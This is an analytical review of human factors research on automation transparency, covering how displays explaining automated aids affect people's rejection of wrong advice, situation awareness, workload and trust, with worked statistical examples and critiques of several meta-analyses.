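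The task also made the failure fairly easy to notice. The aid presented each recommendation for approval, so the controller was already focused on the decision when the bad advice appeared. The captain of Flight 006 had no such prompt, because the autopilot made its growing corrections without requiring his approval. The controller experiment is therefore evidence that transparency helps someone who is about to judge a piece of advice, but much weaker evidence that it will alert someone who has stopped watching.

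Another limitation, which Wickens points out, is that the team tested failures only of the decision aid and not of simpler automation that helps with assessing the situation. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether transparency removes the extra performance loss that a higher degree of automation causes when it fails. He says the full experiment "remains to be done".

### When the simpler automation fails too

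In the controller experiment, the vertical display remained correct while the aid was wrong. Researchers at the University of Western Australia examined what happens when the supporting information can fail too. They gave 192 participants a simulated air traffic control task with two kinds of automation. The simpler kind highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts, while the more advanced kind resolved them. Participants had one kind or both, and the automation failed only once.

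| Automation provided | What failed | Participants who missed the failure, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced only | Advanced | – |
| Both | Advanced only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Simple only | Simple | 42 points more |

When the highlighting kept working, participants also detected the advanced automation's failure 23.6 seconds faster than those without highlighting. But when the highlighting failed too, they were more likely to miss the problem than if they had never had it. The researchers concluded that participants had relied too heavily on the highlighting to know where to look.

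The bottom row fits poorly with a simple version of the lumberjack analogy, which predicts that people will cope better when a lower degree of automation fails. The lower-degree automation here directed participants' attention. A participant who expects every conflict to be highlighted has little reason to examine the other aircraft, and this may matter more than who makes the final decision.

Highlighting differs slightly from transparency because it doesn't explain what the advanced automation is doing. But people can rely on a transparent display in the same way if they treat it as a complete picture of the situation. In that case, whether the display helps depends on how often it and the automation fail together.

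The experiment's results allow a rough estimate. Let *p* be the proportion of advanced-automation failures in which the highlighting fails as well. Compared with having the advanced automation alone, adding the highlighting changes the percentage of people who miss a failure by

−8 × (1 − *p*) + 15 × *p* = 23*p* − 8 percentage points

This is zero when *p* is about 0.35. If the highlighting fails in more than about a third of these cases, it causes more missed failures than it prevents. The threshold is only rough, because it comes from one experiment and ignores both the faster detection and the occasions when only the highlighting fails. But it shows that a display can be accurate most of the time and still do harm if its rare errors coincide with the automation's.

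Shared sensors and data make such coincidences likely. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, automated systems acted on incorrect sensor readings. A display that used the same readings to explain the automation's actions could have made them look reasonable. In the robotic-arm experiment, the autopilot and the guidance line used the same wrong coordinates, so a person who compared the arm's path with the line would have found nothing wrong.

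In her experiments on snowfall forecasts, Short distinguishes two kinds of error, which helps explain what raw data can reveal. Some errors came from a faulty calculation, so the raw data disagreed with the prediction and an attentive user could catch the mistake. Others came from the difficulty of predicting the weather. In those cases the raw data agreed with the wrong prediction, and the user had little chance of noticing the error. A bad sensor is similarly hard to catch, because the automation may process its false readings perfectly.

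Designers can reduce the risk by giving people at least one source of information that the automation doesn't use. They can also label the sensor behind each important reading and alert the user when two sensors disagree. In the robotic-arm experiment, the three camera views were an independent source, because they showed the arm and its surroundings regardless of what coordinates the autopilot had. The people supervising the autopilot still did worst when it steered towards the table, so an independent view helps little unless people keep looking at it.

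## Does transparency help people reject wrong advice?

People can use advice better by accepting more of it when it is right or rejecting more of it when it is wrong. Shayne Loft and his colleagues at the University of Western Australia have measured each separately in a series of experiments on one task, in which students accept or reject an automated aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle. More transparency has usually made the students more accurate overall, but nearly all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. They caught about as many of the aid's errors as they did with less transparency.

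Keeping the task the same avoids much of Rajabiyazdi's objection to pooling unlike experiments, because the displays, decisions and participants differ little. But the results cover only one kind of work, responding to proposals from automation. Participants did this in six of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. Many operators instead watch a system that acts without their approval.

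### One mission

On each mission, a map shows a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. The participant chooses the better vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Lower is better on all three, and percentages show how much each counts on that mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, and a symbol changes one of a vehicle's scores by a stated amount only if it lies on that vehicle's path.

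The aid, called the Recommender, works from the same information and labels its choice Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or picks Plan B, and then learns which was right. Suppose, in an invented mission, that travel time counts for 80 percent. Vehicle 1 would take 30 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 36, but a storm on vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. The aid leaves out the storm and recommends vehicle 1.

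| | Low-transparency display | High-transparency display |
|---|---|---|
| How much each measure counts | Larger table rows for measures that count more | The same |
| Which vehicle the aid rates better on each measure | No information | Labels reading "better" and "poorer", and a green border around the better score |
| How the aid calculated each score | No information | A bar for each score, with a symbol for every condition the aid included and the amount it added or subtracted |
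| What the participant sees in the example | Travel time counts most | Vehicle 1's bar stands at 30 minutes, with no storm symbol above it |

With the high-transparency display, a participant can catch the mistake by noticing that the storm on the map is missing from the bar. But the display also labels vehicle 1 "better" on travel time and outlines its bar in green, so someone who reads only the labels will find apparent support for the wrong choice.

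The map is always correct, so an attentive participant could catch every error. On some missions the aid makes a mistake too small to change its choice, so participants can't simply refuse the advice whenever something looks wrong. Because they see the aid fail repeatedly, the experiments do not test how people respond to a first failure.

### Sensitivity and bias

The hit rate is the percentage of right advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the percentage of wrong advice that they reject. Neither rate means much alone, since someone who accepts all advice has a hit rate of 100 percent but catches no errors. Loft's group therefore uses two measures from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between people's ability to tell two things apart and their tendency to give one answer.

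Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. It is a different quantity from the effect size *d*. Bias, written *c*, is the tendency to accept or refuse advice regardless of whether it is right. The formulas are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the proportion of wrong advice that the person accepts. The function *z* converts a proportion to a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that the person cannot tell right advice from wrong, and a negative *c* means that they lean towards agreeing.

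Suppose people accept 80 percent of right advice and refuse 60 percent of wrong advice with a low-transparency display. With a high-transparency display, they accept 90 percent and refuse 62 percent. Their sensitivity rises from about 1.10 to 1.59, and their bias moves from −0.29 to −0.49, a stronger leaning towards agreeing. If the aid is right 75 percent of the time, the percentage of correct decisions is

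low transparency: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75

high transparency: 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 62 = 83

Accepting good advice accounts for 7.5 of the 8 extra points, and catching errors for only half a point.

With the display, people got better at telling right advice from wrong, but they also became readier to agree, so they rejected wrong advice about as often as before. If their sensitivity had stayed at 1.10 while their hit rate rose to 90 percent, their correct rejection rate would have fallen to about 43 percent. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if they had gained the same sensitivity without becoming readier to agree.

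| Per 100 missions | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Good advice refused | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 80% | 60% | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| High transparency | 90% | 62% | 7.5 | 9.5 | 83 |
| High transparency, bias unchanged | 86% | 69% | 10.4 | 7.7 | 82 |

Overall accuracy is almost the same in the last two rows, but people accept noticeably less wrong advice in the last row. Leaning towards an adviser that is usually right makes sense if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. But if accepting wrong advice is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as refusing good advice, people would do better to keep their original bias. In aviation or medicine, the ratio could easily be much higher.

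### Six experiments pooled

Real participants behave much like the invented ones. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the high-transparency display raised hit rates and sensitivity, and strengthened the bias towards agreeing, but correct rejection rates hardly changed.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reported two further experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. The experiments were mainly about letting people choose how much information to see, but each student also completed 50 missions with each fixed display. The table gives the effects of the high-transparency display in all three experiments. Because every student used both displays, the effects are measured in standard deviations of the students' individual changes between displays. The 2024 figures come from dividing the published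 *F* by the number of students and taking the square root.

| Experiment | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Sensitivity | Bias towards agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (131 students) | +0.71 | No clear change | +0.43 | +0.47 |
| 2025, first (73 students) | +0.43 | No clear change | No clear change | +0.54 |
| 2025, second (88 students) | +0.46 | No clear change | Borderline gain | Borderline increase |

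The weak results for sensitivity in 2025 were unexpected. The team had chosen its sample size to give a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, a figure from its earlier work. In the first experiment, students saw the map and weightings for six seconds before the advice appeared, which may have given them time to start working out the answer themselves. The two displays also alternated at random, which may have made it hard for students to develop a routine for using the extra information.

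The second experiment removed the preview and gave each display its own block of missions. The overall difference in sensitivity across the three conditions still narrowly missed statistical significance, although a direct comparison showed higher sensitivity with high transparency than with low. Practice may also have mattered, since the displays made no difference to sensitivity in the first block, but students with the high-transparency display did better in the last (*d* = 0.60). That comparison involves only 58 people, so it is suggestive at best.

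Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these two experiments with four earlier ones in a random-effects analysis. On average, high transparency significantly improved hit rates and sensitivity, made correct decisions faster and lowered perceived workload. It also significantly increased the bias towards agreeing, and did not significantly improve correct rejection rates. In one of the four earlier experiments, from Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, the benefit also came mostly from hits.

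Correct rejection rates are noisier than hit rates because wrong advice is rarer. In the 2024 experiment, each student saw 75 right recommendations and only 25 wrong ones with each display. Even so, the test statistic implies an effect on correct rejections of less than 0.09 in either direction, and the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is at most about 0.26. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that limit would mean catching about 5 more wrong recommendations in every 100. A small benefit is possible, but one as large as the improvement in hit rates is very unlikely.

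### How reliability changes the result

People have good reason to check an aid more closely when it often fails. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Loft and colleagues gave 193 participants an aid that was correct on either 65 or 90 percent of 120 missions. Half the participants at each reliability level had a medium-transparency display, which showed the aid's final scores. The other half had a high-transparency display, which also showed how the aid had calculated them.

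Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the aid's information was accurate. The researchers counted a hit only if someone accepted the right plan and judged the information correctly. Hit rates were 94 percent with the high-transparency display and 88 percent with the medium one. People using the medium display scored far fewer hits when the aid was less reliable (*d* = 1.06), but reliability made no significant difference with the high-transparency display. Seeing the calculations apparently let people recognise good advice even from a less reliable aid.

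The display protected people less against wrong advice from an aid they had reason to trust. With high transparency, participants caught 76 percent of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but only 65 percent of those from the more reliable one. With the medium display, those using the more reliable aid caught 67 percent, so the additional information made no real difference to them.

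The researchers suspect that participants stopped checking the display closely once the aid had proved reliable. This is a plausible explanation for the 11-point drop, but the drop itself is uncertain because the effect of reliability did not differ significantly between the displays. The more reliable aid also made mistakes on only 12 missions, and some of those mistakes were too small to affect its advice, so each participant had few errors to catch.

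### Confidence ratings

If people check too little because the aid is usually right, warning them when it is less reliable might help. The confidence ratings in the 2024 experiment could have served as such a warning. Students learned in training that advice rated "highly" confident would be right 90 percent of the time and advice rated "somewhat" confident 60 percent. Tatasciore and colleagues hoped the lower rating would prompt students to check the transparent display for mistakes.

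When the aid was rated only somewhat confident, students refused more wrong advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. But they also refused more good advice, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from wrong, did not change. The high-transparency display did not alter this pattern, which is discouraging because it contained the information they needed to make that distinction.

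Confidence ratings worked better in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. The aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so a pilot who rejected all of it would have been right 75 percent of the time. A student who rejected all the advice that the vehicle aid rated as somewhat confident would have been right only 40 percent of the time. A warning can therefore help without further checking if the advice it marks is usually wrong. If the advice is more likely to be right than wrong, people need a way to check each case, and they need to use it.

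### Letting people choose

Tatasciore and colleagues also tried to make people study the display by letting them ask for it. They reasoned that people who choose to see information probably expect it to be useful and will process it more thoroughly. In both 2025 experiments, students could choose between low and high transparency on 50 of the 150 missions. The extra information appeared without delay or penalty.

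They still asked for it on only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. Of the 161 students, 33 never asked for it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not improve accuracy compared with either fixed display.

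The students tended to ask for information on harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway, so the researchers could not tell how much it helped. This result therefore doesn't show that they asked for too little. In an experiment by Vered and colleagues, people who could request information did so on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were similarly accurate. Letting people choose when to see information may save time, but there is little sign so far that it helps them catch errors.

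### When transparency made things worse

A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, including Loft, also involved managing uncrewed vehicles, but its results were worse. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency strengthened the bias towards agreeing with advice, lowered the rate at which people correctly rejected it, and reduced sensitivity. The drop in sensitivity means that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more willing to accept advice.

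Overall accuracy can stay the same despite this kind of harm. Suppose that, in the invented example, a display raises hits from 80 to 85 percent and lowers correct rejections from 60 to 45 percent. If the advice is right 75 percent of the time, people would still make 75 percent of their decisions correctly, but they would accept nearly 14 wrong recommendations per 100 missions instead of 10.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people might miss errors because transparency leads them to check advice less. Participants in a similar vehicle task could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they used it. With more transparency they checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers regarded less checking as a benefit, which is fair in this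 task because accuracy did not suffer. Less checking would be worrying in a workplace where independent checks are the main protection against rare errors.

By contrast, when a mistake would cost more, participants checked more often and rejected more wrong advice, though they also reported a higher workload. Higher stakes did not improve accuracy in the first 2025 experiment, which used the same kind of financial incentive. One difference is that participants in the earlier experiment could pay for a definite check, whereas those in the later experiments had to find mistakes by comparing the display with the map.

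The pooled analysis doesn't seem to include either of these two less favourable results. All four of the earlier experiments in it found that transparency increased sensitivity, so they cannot include the experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues and almost certainly don't include the calculator experiment. Pooling only experiments with nearly identical tasks makes sense, but the pooled benefit then applies to a particular set of displays. A wider analysis would probably find a smaller improvement in accuracy and a less reassuring result for correct rejections.

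### Taking away the recommendation

People may miss errors because a recommendation discourages them from thinking for themselves. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra information would be more useful without a recommendation. They divided 142 students into three groups, which received no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5 percent of the time, and 60 without.

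Recommendations raised accuracy from 85 to 89 percent. With recommendations, students who had additional information chose the right vehicle 91 percent of the time, significantly more often than students without it (*d* = 0.50). Without recommendations, the additional information made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted the opposite pattern. The difference between the two effects was not itself significant, so the results are weak evidence that information helps only alongside a recommendation.

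There was slight evidence that people examine information more carefully without a recommendation. Students correctly judged whether the information was accurate on 94 percent of missions without recommendations and 93 percent with them. The difference was statistically significant but too small to justify removing recommendations. The comparison of vehicle choices combines all missions, so it doesn't show whether people chose better without a recommendation on the missions where the recommendation would have been wrong.

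### Catching errors

Differences between the displays may explain why the University of Western Australia results seem to conflict with the air traffic control experiment, in which a side view of the traffic helped participants cope with bad advice. The side view showed the actual positions of aircraft, so a dangerous recommendation would look dangerous. The vehicle display shows the aid's own calculations, and a wrong calculation can look convincing unless the participant compares it with the map. A display that shows the aid's figures beside the original data, and marks any condition the aid has left out, might do more to help people reject wrong advice.

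The distinction between accuracy and catching errors matters more as automation becomes more reliable, because people already accept most of a reliable aid's good advice. Judging from the published averages and test statistics in the experiment with 193 participants, high transparency raised hit rates by about 10 percentage points for the less reliable aid but only about 2 points for the more reliable one. With an even more reliable system, almost all the remaining benefit would have to come from catching its rare errors, and Loft's group has found no dependable improvement there. Designers of such systems should therefore test a transparent display by planting wrong advice and measuring how often people reject it.

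## Does transparency improve situation awareness, and does that improve performance?

Transparency probably improves situation awareness in some kinds of work, but awareness predicts performance only modestly. The usual argument for transparent displays is that showing people what the automation is doing should improve their grasp of the situation, which should in turn improve their performance. Either step can fail. In the second step, for example, a pilot may know where every aircraft is and still choose a bad manoeuvre, or may follow good advice successfully with little idea of the surrounding traffic.

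### How researchers measure awareness

The most established way to measure situation awareness is to stop a simulation without warning, hide the screen and ask people what was happening. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), with US Army aviators who were handling several simulated cockpit tasks at once. They tested perception by asking about the current state of a set of monitoring lights, comprehension by asking which tasks the automation had taken over during the previous round, and projection by asking how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. Software compared the answers with the true state of the simulation.

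Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how much attention the task demanded, how much they had available, and how well they understood the situation. The ratings are quick to collect and don't interrupt the task, but people can't report what they don't know they missed, so they may rate their awareness as good when it is poor.

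The two methods can produce different results for the same people. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. They suggest that SART may measure confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself. Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, published a meta-analysis of this mismatch in 2020, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*.

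Testers still have no standard way to measure situation awareness, even though US military systems often have to maintain or improve it (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*). *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of systematic reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, but also concerns about its practicality.

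Even a well-run SAGAT test can exaggerate the benefit of transparency if some of its questions concern information that only the transparent display contains. For example, a test might have seven questions about the surrounding traffic and three about a collision-avoidance aid's planned actions. People without the transparent display would have to guess among four possible answers to each of those three questions.

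| Questions | Correct with the opaque display | Correct with the transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Seven about the traffic | 60% | 60% |
| Three about the aid's plans | 25% | 80% |
| All ten | 49.5% | 66% |

If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the overall effect is very large (*d* = 1.1), even though people don't understand the traffic any better.

Questions about the automation are still worth asking. A pilot supervising an autopilot needs to know when it is close to its limit, and a display that shows this usefully improves the pilot's awareness. But researchers should score such questions separately from those about the outside world, because a high combined score may only show that people read the extra display.

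### Nine studies

Nine of the 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues measured situation awareness. Five found some improvement with greater transparency, four found no improvement, and none found a decline. The results differed by the kind of work participants did.

| What participants did | Studies | Studies measuring awareness | Awareness with more transparency | Workload with more transparency |
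|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to the automation's proposals | 6 | 1 | Better on SAGAT, unchanged on SART | No change found |
| Supervised the automation and stepped in | 5 | 4 | Better in three, unchanged in one | Lower in three, higher in one |
| Only monitored the automation | 6 | 4 | Better in one, unchanged in three | Lower in one, higher in one |

The count of five out of nine overstates the evidence, because only two studies found a clear overall improvement. Both came from one team, which studied people supervising drones. The display showed a drone's past, present and projected flight path, or the drone sent messages about what it could and couldn't do for itself. The other three studies had partial results. One found better awareness only on SAGAT, one found better comprehension and projection but did not report an overall score, and one found an improvement in only one of its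 three experiments. A study that tests several levels of awareness, or uses several instruments, has more chances to find at least one improvement.

Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes three experiments with licensed operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. In the first, a more transparent interface reported which equipment had failed but not why, and operators' ratings of their own awareness did not change. In the second, operators rated their awareness higher when spoken feedback gave both the failure and the reason than when it gave only the failure or when there was no spoken feedback. These results fit the idea that people need more help understanding what is happening than perceiving it, but the evidence comes only from self-ratings.

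Some of the null results are also unsurprising because the researchers added little useful information to the display. In one study, participants monitored a robot that reported what it detected and how it was responding, for example that it was turning left because of an obstacle on the right. The more transparent version added that the turn was to avoid a collision, which most people could have worked out. This addition did not improve participants' situation awareness, but it did raise their reported workload, mainly on the physical effort scale. The researchers attributed the increase to the extra text participants had to read.

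The other increase in workload was in an eye-tracking measure. People monitoring a robotic squad member looked at its display for longer when it contained more symbols, which could mean that they were making extra effort or that they were using the information. Across the review, reductions in workload were more common than increases. Four studies found a reduction, although the nuclear study found it in only two of its three experiments.

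The evidence that transparency improves awareness is weakest for people who only monitor, the role closest to that of the captain of Flight 006. Three of the four relevant studies found no improvement. Participants had no need to intervene, so these studies provide little evidence about whether better awareness would have helped them take over. Supervisors, who had to step in from time to time, benefited more, possibly because regular interventions gave them a use for the display and a reason to keep looking at it.

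### Larger collections of studies

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, also examined situation awareness in their broad pool of studies. Pharmer and colleagues report that they found transparency increased it, but don't give the size of the gain. Their account therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much a new display would help.

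The number of studies that measured awareness is probably much smaller than the total in the pool. Rajabiyazdi found 46 experiments that met her conditions, of which only 12 measured awareness and 38 measured trust. She had not yet pooled the 12 when she presented her work. Few researchers check whether transparency restores awareness, which is odd because lost awareness is one of the main explanations for the out-of-the-loop problem.

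### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

Van de Merwe followed the review with an experiment in the same doctoral project, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. He and his colleagues designed displays for an autonomous system that keeps ships from colliding or running aground. They first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information the work requires, then refined the designs in workshops with five navigators, preparation that many transparency experiments skip.

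In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted what the system was doing in 16 simple and complex traffic situations. The study used four levels of transparency, which differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

Greater transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, but transparency cancelled this effect for comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels. Navigators could still understand the system's reasoning in complex traffic, when a supervisor is most likely to need help.

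Despite the improvement, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. The researchers warn developers to be careful about using such displays when time is short. A driver with two seconds to take the wheel has no time to study the system's reasons, unlike a navigator with ten minutes to judge a ship's planned turn.

The experiment is good evidence that professionals can absorb a large amount of information about a system without feeling overloaded. It is weaker evidence about their awareness of the sea around them. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, and comprehension included understanding its reasoning. Those who couldn't see that reasoning had to infer it, so some improvement from showing it was almost guaranteed. The experiment also does not show whether the navigators would have spotted a dangerous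 manoeuvre sooner or taken over more successfully.

### Army aviators and an extra panel

Vogl and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. In their study, 24 aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on target and balanced fuel between tanks. An automated system estimated their workload from the demands of these tasks and took over some of them when the estimate was high.

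The transparent version added a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would take over or hand back a task. It also gave the aviators some control over how the system made these decisions. The opaque version had only a set of switches. The team also varied who decided on a handover. In the voluntary version, the system suggested a change and the aviator decided, while in the forced version the system made the change itself. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with each combination.

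The researchers concluded that transparency increased workload and reduced comprehension and projection, and they recommended opaque displays for demanding phases of flight. But their averages support only part of this. SAGAT scores run from 0 to 1.

| Level of awareness | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
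| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Comprehension was indeed lower with the transparent display. But average projection scores were more than twice as high with it, although Vogl and colleagues write that opaque displays improved projection. They may have scored some answers by how far those answers deviated from the truth, in which case a high projection score could mean a large error. But they state that higher scores always mean better awareness. Unless they clarify this, the projection result can't count for or against transparency.

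The workload finding has a similar problem. The aviators rated their workload almost the same with both displays. In the separate tests, transparency had a significant effect only on multitasking efficiency and the warning-light task, and average scores on both were better with the transparent display. The main statistical test combined ten measures and showed that the two displays produced different patterns of results, which doesn't establish that either display was more tiring. The recommendation to hide information from aviators therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

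Average comprehension was about 0.64 with forced handovers and 0.84 with voluntary ones, a clearer and much larger difference than the one between the displays. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated. Aviators in the voluntary condition had made those decisions themselves, so they may have found the answer easier to remember.

The result is relevant to Wickens's free-lunch hypothesis, which holds that transparency lets people stay aware while the automation does as much as before. Leaving the decision with the aviators improved comprehension more than showing them how the system decided. But perception was somewhat lower with voluntary handovers, perhaps because considering each suggestion took attention away from the lights and gauges.

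### From awareness to performance

Even a reliable gain in awareness helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions or faster action. Bakdash et al. (2021) collected 678 results on the relationship between awareness and performance from 77 papers, which used ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26.

If awareness and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means that someone with above-average awareness has about a 58 percent chance of performing above average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, or chances of about 45 to 70 percent. Awareness therefore predicts performance fairly well in some settings and not at all in others.

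Bakdash and his colleagues conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that major theories of awareness may need revision. Their average correlation could understate the true relationship, because a few questions during a simulation are a noisy measure of what someone knows. If noise made up half of the variation in awareness scores and a fifth of the variation in performance scores, a measured correlation of 0.26 would reflect a true one of about 0.41.

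Correlations can also exaggerate the practical value of awareness. Experienced pilots tend to know more about the traffic and fly better, so the two would be correlated even if that knowledge didn't improve their flying. To test whether it does, researchers have to change people's awareness and measure whether their performance changes.

### The dispute over Endsley's synthesis

Endsley had published a more favourable synthesis of similar research, with average correlations of 0.41 to 0.53 depending on the type of measure. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, argue that these figures are high because she averaged only correlations that were positive and at least close to statistical significance. She also gave a paper the full score for "predictiveness" if it contained a single significant positive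 correlation, however many other correlations it reported.

Endsley asked whether *any* measure of awareness in a study predicted *any* measure of performance, because not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. Knowing another aircraft's altitude may help a pilot avoid a collision, but it won't help with balancing fuel. Most studies measure only a few aspects of performance, so even if a study measures awareness well, it might miss the aspects that awareness affects.

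The principle is sensible, but statistical significance is a poor way to identify relevant pairs. The typical study had 24 participants. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant on a one-sided test, so the average excludes weaker results even if they are accurate. Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of Endsley's 46 papers and included all 241 reported correlations.

| | Significant or nearly significant results only | All reported results |
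|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Share of the 241 results below 0.46 | – | 92% |

The scoring of papers has the same flaw. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test in a study of 24 people has a 41 percent chance of being significant. With three independent tests, the typical number, the chance of at least one significant result rises to 79 percent. Even if awareness and performance were unrelated, three tests would produce at least one significant positive correlation about 14 percent of the time.

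Bakdash and colleagues are right that the higher figures are unreliable. A better way to address Endsley's point would be to decide which questions are relevant to which tasks before looking at the results. The average correlation for the relevant pairs could be well above 0.29, but discarding weak correlations afterwards can't establish that.

They acknowledge that their own figure also has weaknesses. They did not search the literature systematically, and 12 of the 38 papers probably would not qualify for a proper meta-analysis, mostly because the original researchers treated repeated measurements of one person as if they came from different people. They also found 139 further results that the original papers left out or described only as non-significant, and including those would probably lower the average. Endsley does not seem to have published a direct reply, though she had earlier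 answered critics who called the concept of situation awareness circular.

The figures of 0.26 and 0.29 come from overlapping teams and data, so they don't confirm each other. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a separate meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, reports a "moderate" positive association between situation awareness and performance. A correlation of about 0.3 is conventionally considered medium, so this result may differ from the 2021 one more in wording than in size. Of the factors the analysis linked to awareness, task type had the strongest association, which is another reason not to expect one display feature to have the same effect everywhere.

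### Combining the two links

When both relationships are moderate, the expected effect of one through the other is small. Suppose a transparent display improves measured awareness by half a standard deviation, and awareness fully explains its correlation of 0.26 with performance. The expected improvement in performance through awareness is

0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13 standard deviations

The result could plausibly range from a slight loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.30. If half of the variation in awareness scores is noise, the expected gain doubles to 0.26, which is still modest.

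An experiment would need about 930 people per display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.13. Small experiments should therefore often find better awareness but no clear change in performance. Such a result doesn't show that awareness is useless, but a gain in awareness isn't enough to show that the display will help people do their jobs.

The same calculation casts doubt on awareness as the main explanation for the large reduction in errors that Sargent and colleagues found. To reduce errors by 0.99 standard deviations through awareness alone, at a correlation of 0.26, a display would have to raise awareness by nearly four standard deviations. Either the reduction in errors is overstated, or transparency mostly helps in other ways. For instance, a display might make advice easier to check without teaching the user much about the wider situation.

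Studies that measured both outcomes also suggest that performance can improve for reasons other than better situation awareness. In Skraaning and Jamieson's first nuclear experiment, the transparent interface helped operators respond faster and detect more problems, but they did not rate their awareness higher. In the air traffic control experiment, the vertical display raised awareness most when the aid was reliable but improved performance most when the aid failed.

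If people with a transparent display fail to take over in time, their awareness scores can still help show whether they missed a change, misunderstood it, or knew what was happening and chose the wrong response. But these scores can't replace tests of how people respond when the automation fails.

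## Does transparency raise trust, and is the trust better placed?

Transparency usually raises trust, but there is much less evidence that it helps people trust the right systems at the right times. Most studies ask people how much they trust a system without comparing their answers with its reliability, so a rise in trust could be an improvement or a new source of mistakes.

### Trust, dependence and calibration

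Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Dependence is behaviour, such as how often a person follows a system's advice. Calibration is how well trust or dependence matches the system's reliability. A change to a display can raise both while making calibration worse.

Suppose an aid gives the right advice 70 percent of the time on decisions with two possible answers. Its designers add a persuasive explanation to every recommendation, with these invented results:

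| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 45% | 70% |
| All advice accepted | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Correct decisions | 72.5% | 70.6% |

People trust the aid more and follow it more often, but they make slightly worse decisions because they catch far fewer of its errors. Researchers who measured only trust, or only how often people followed the aid, would probably report a success.

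Matching the overall acceptance rate to the aid's reliability isn't enough either. Someone who accepts a random 70 percent of this aid's advice matches its reliability but is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Someone who accepts all of it is right 70 percent of the time. To do better than the aid alone, people have to tell its good advice from its bad.

### How much trust rises

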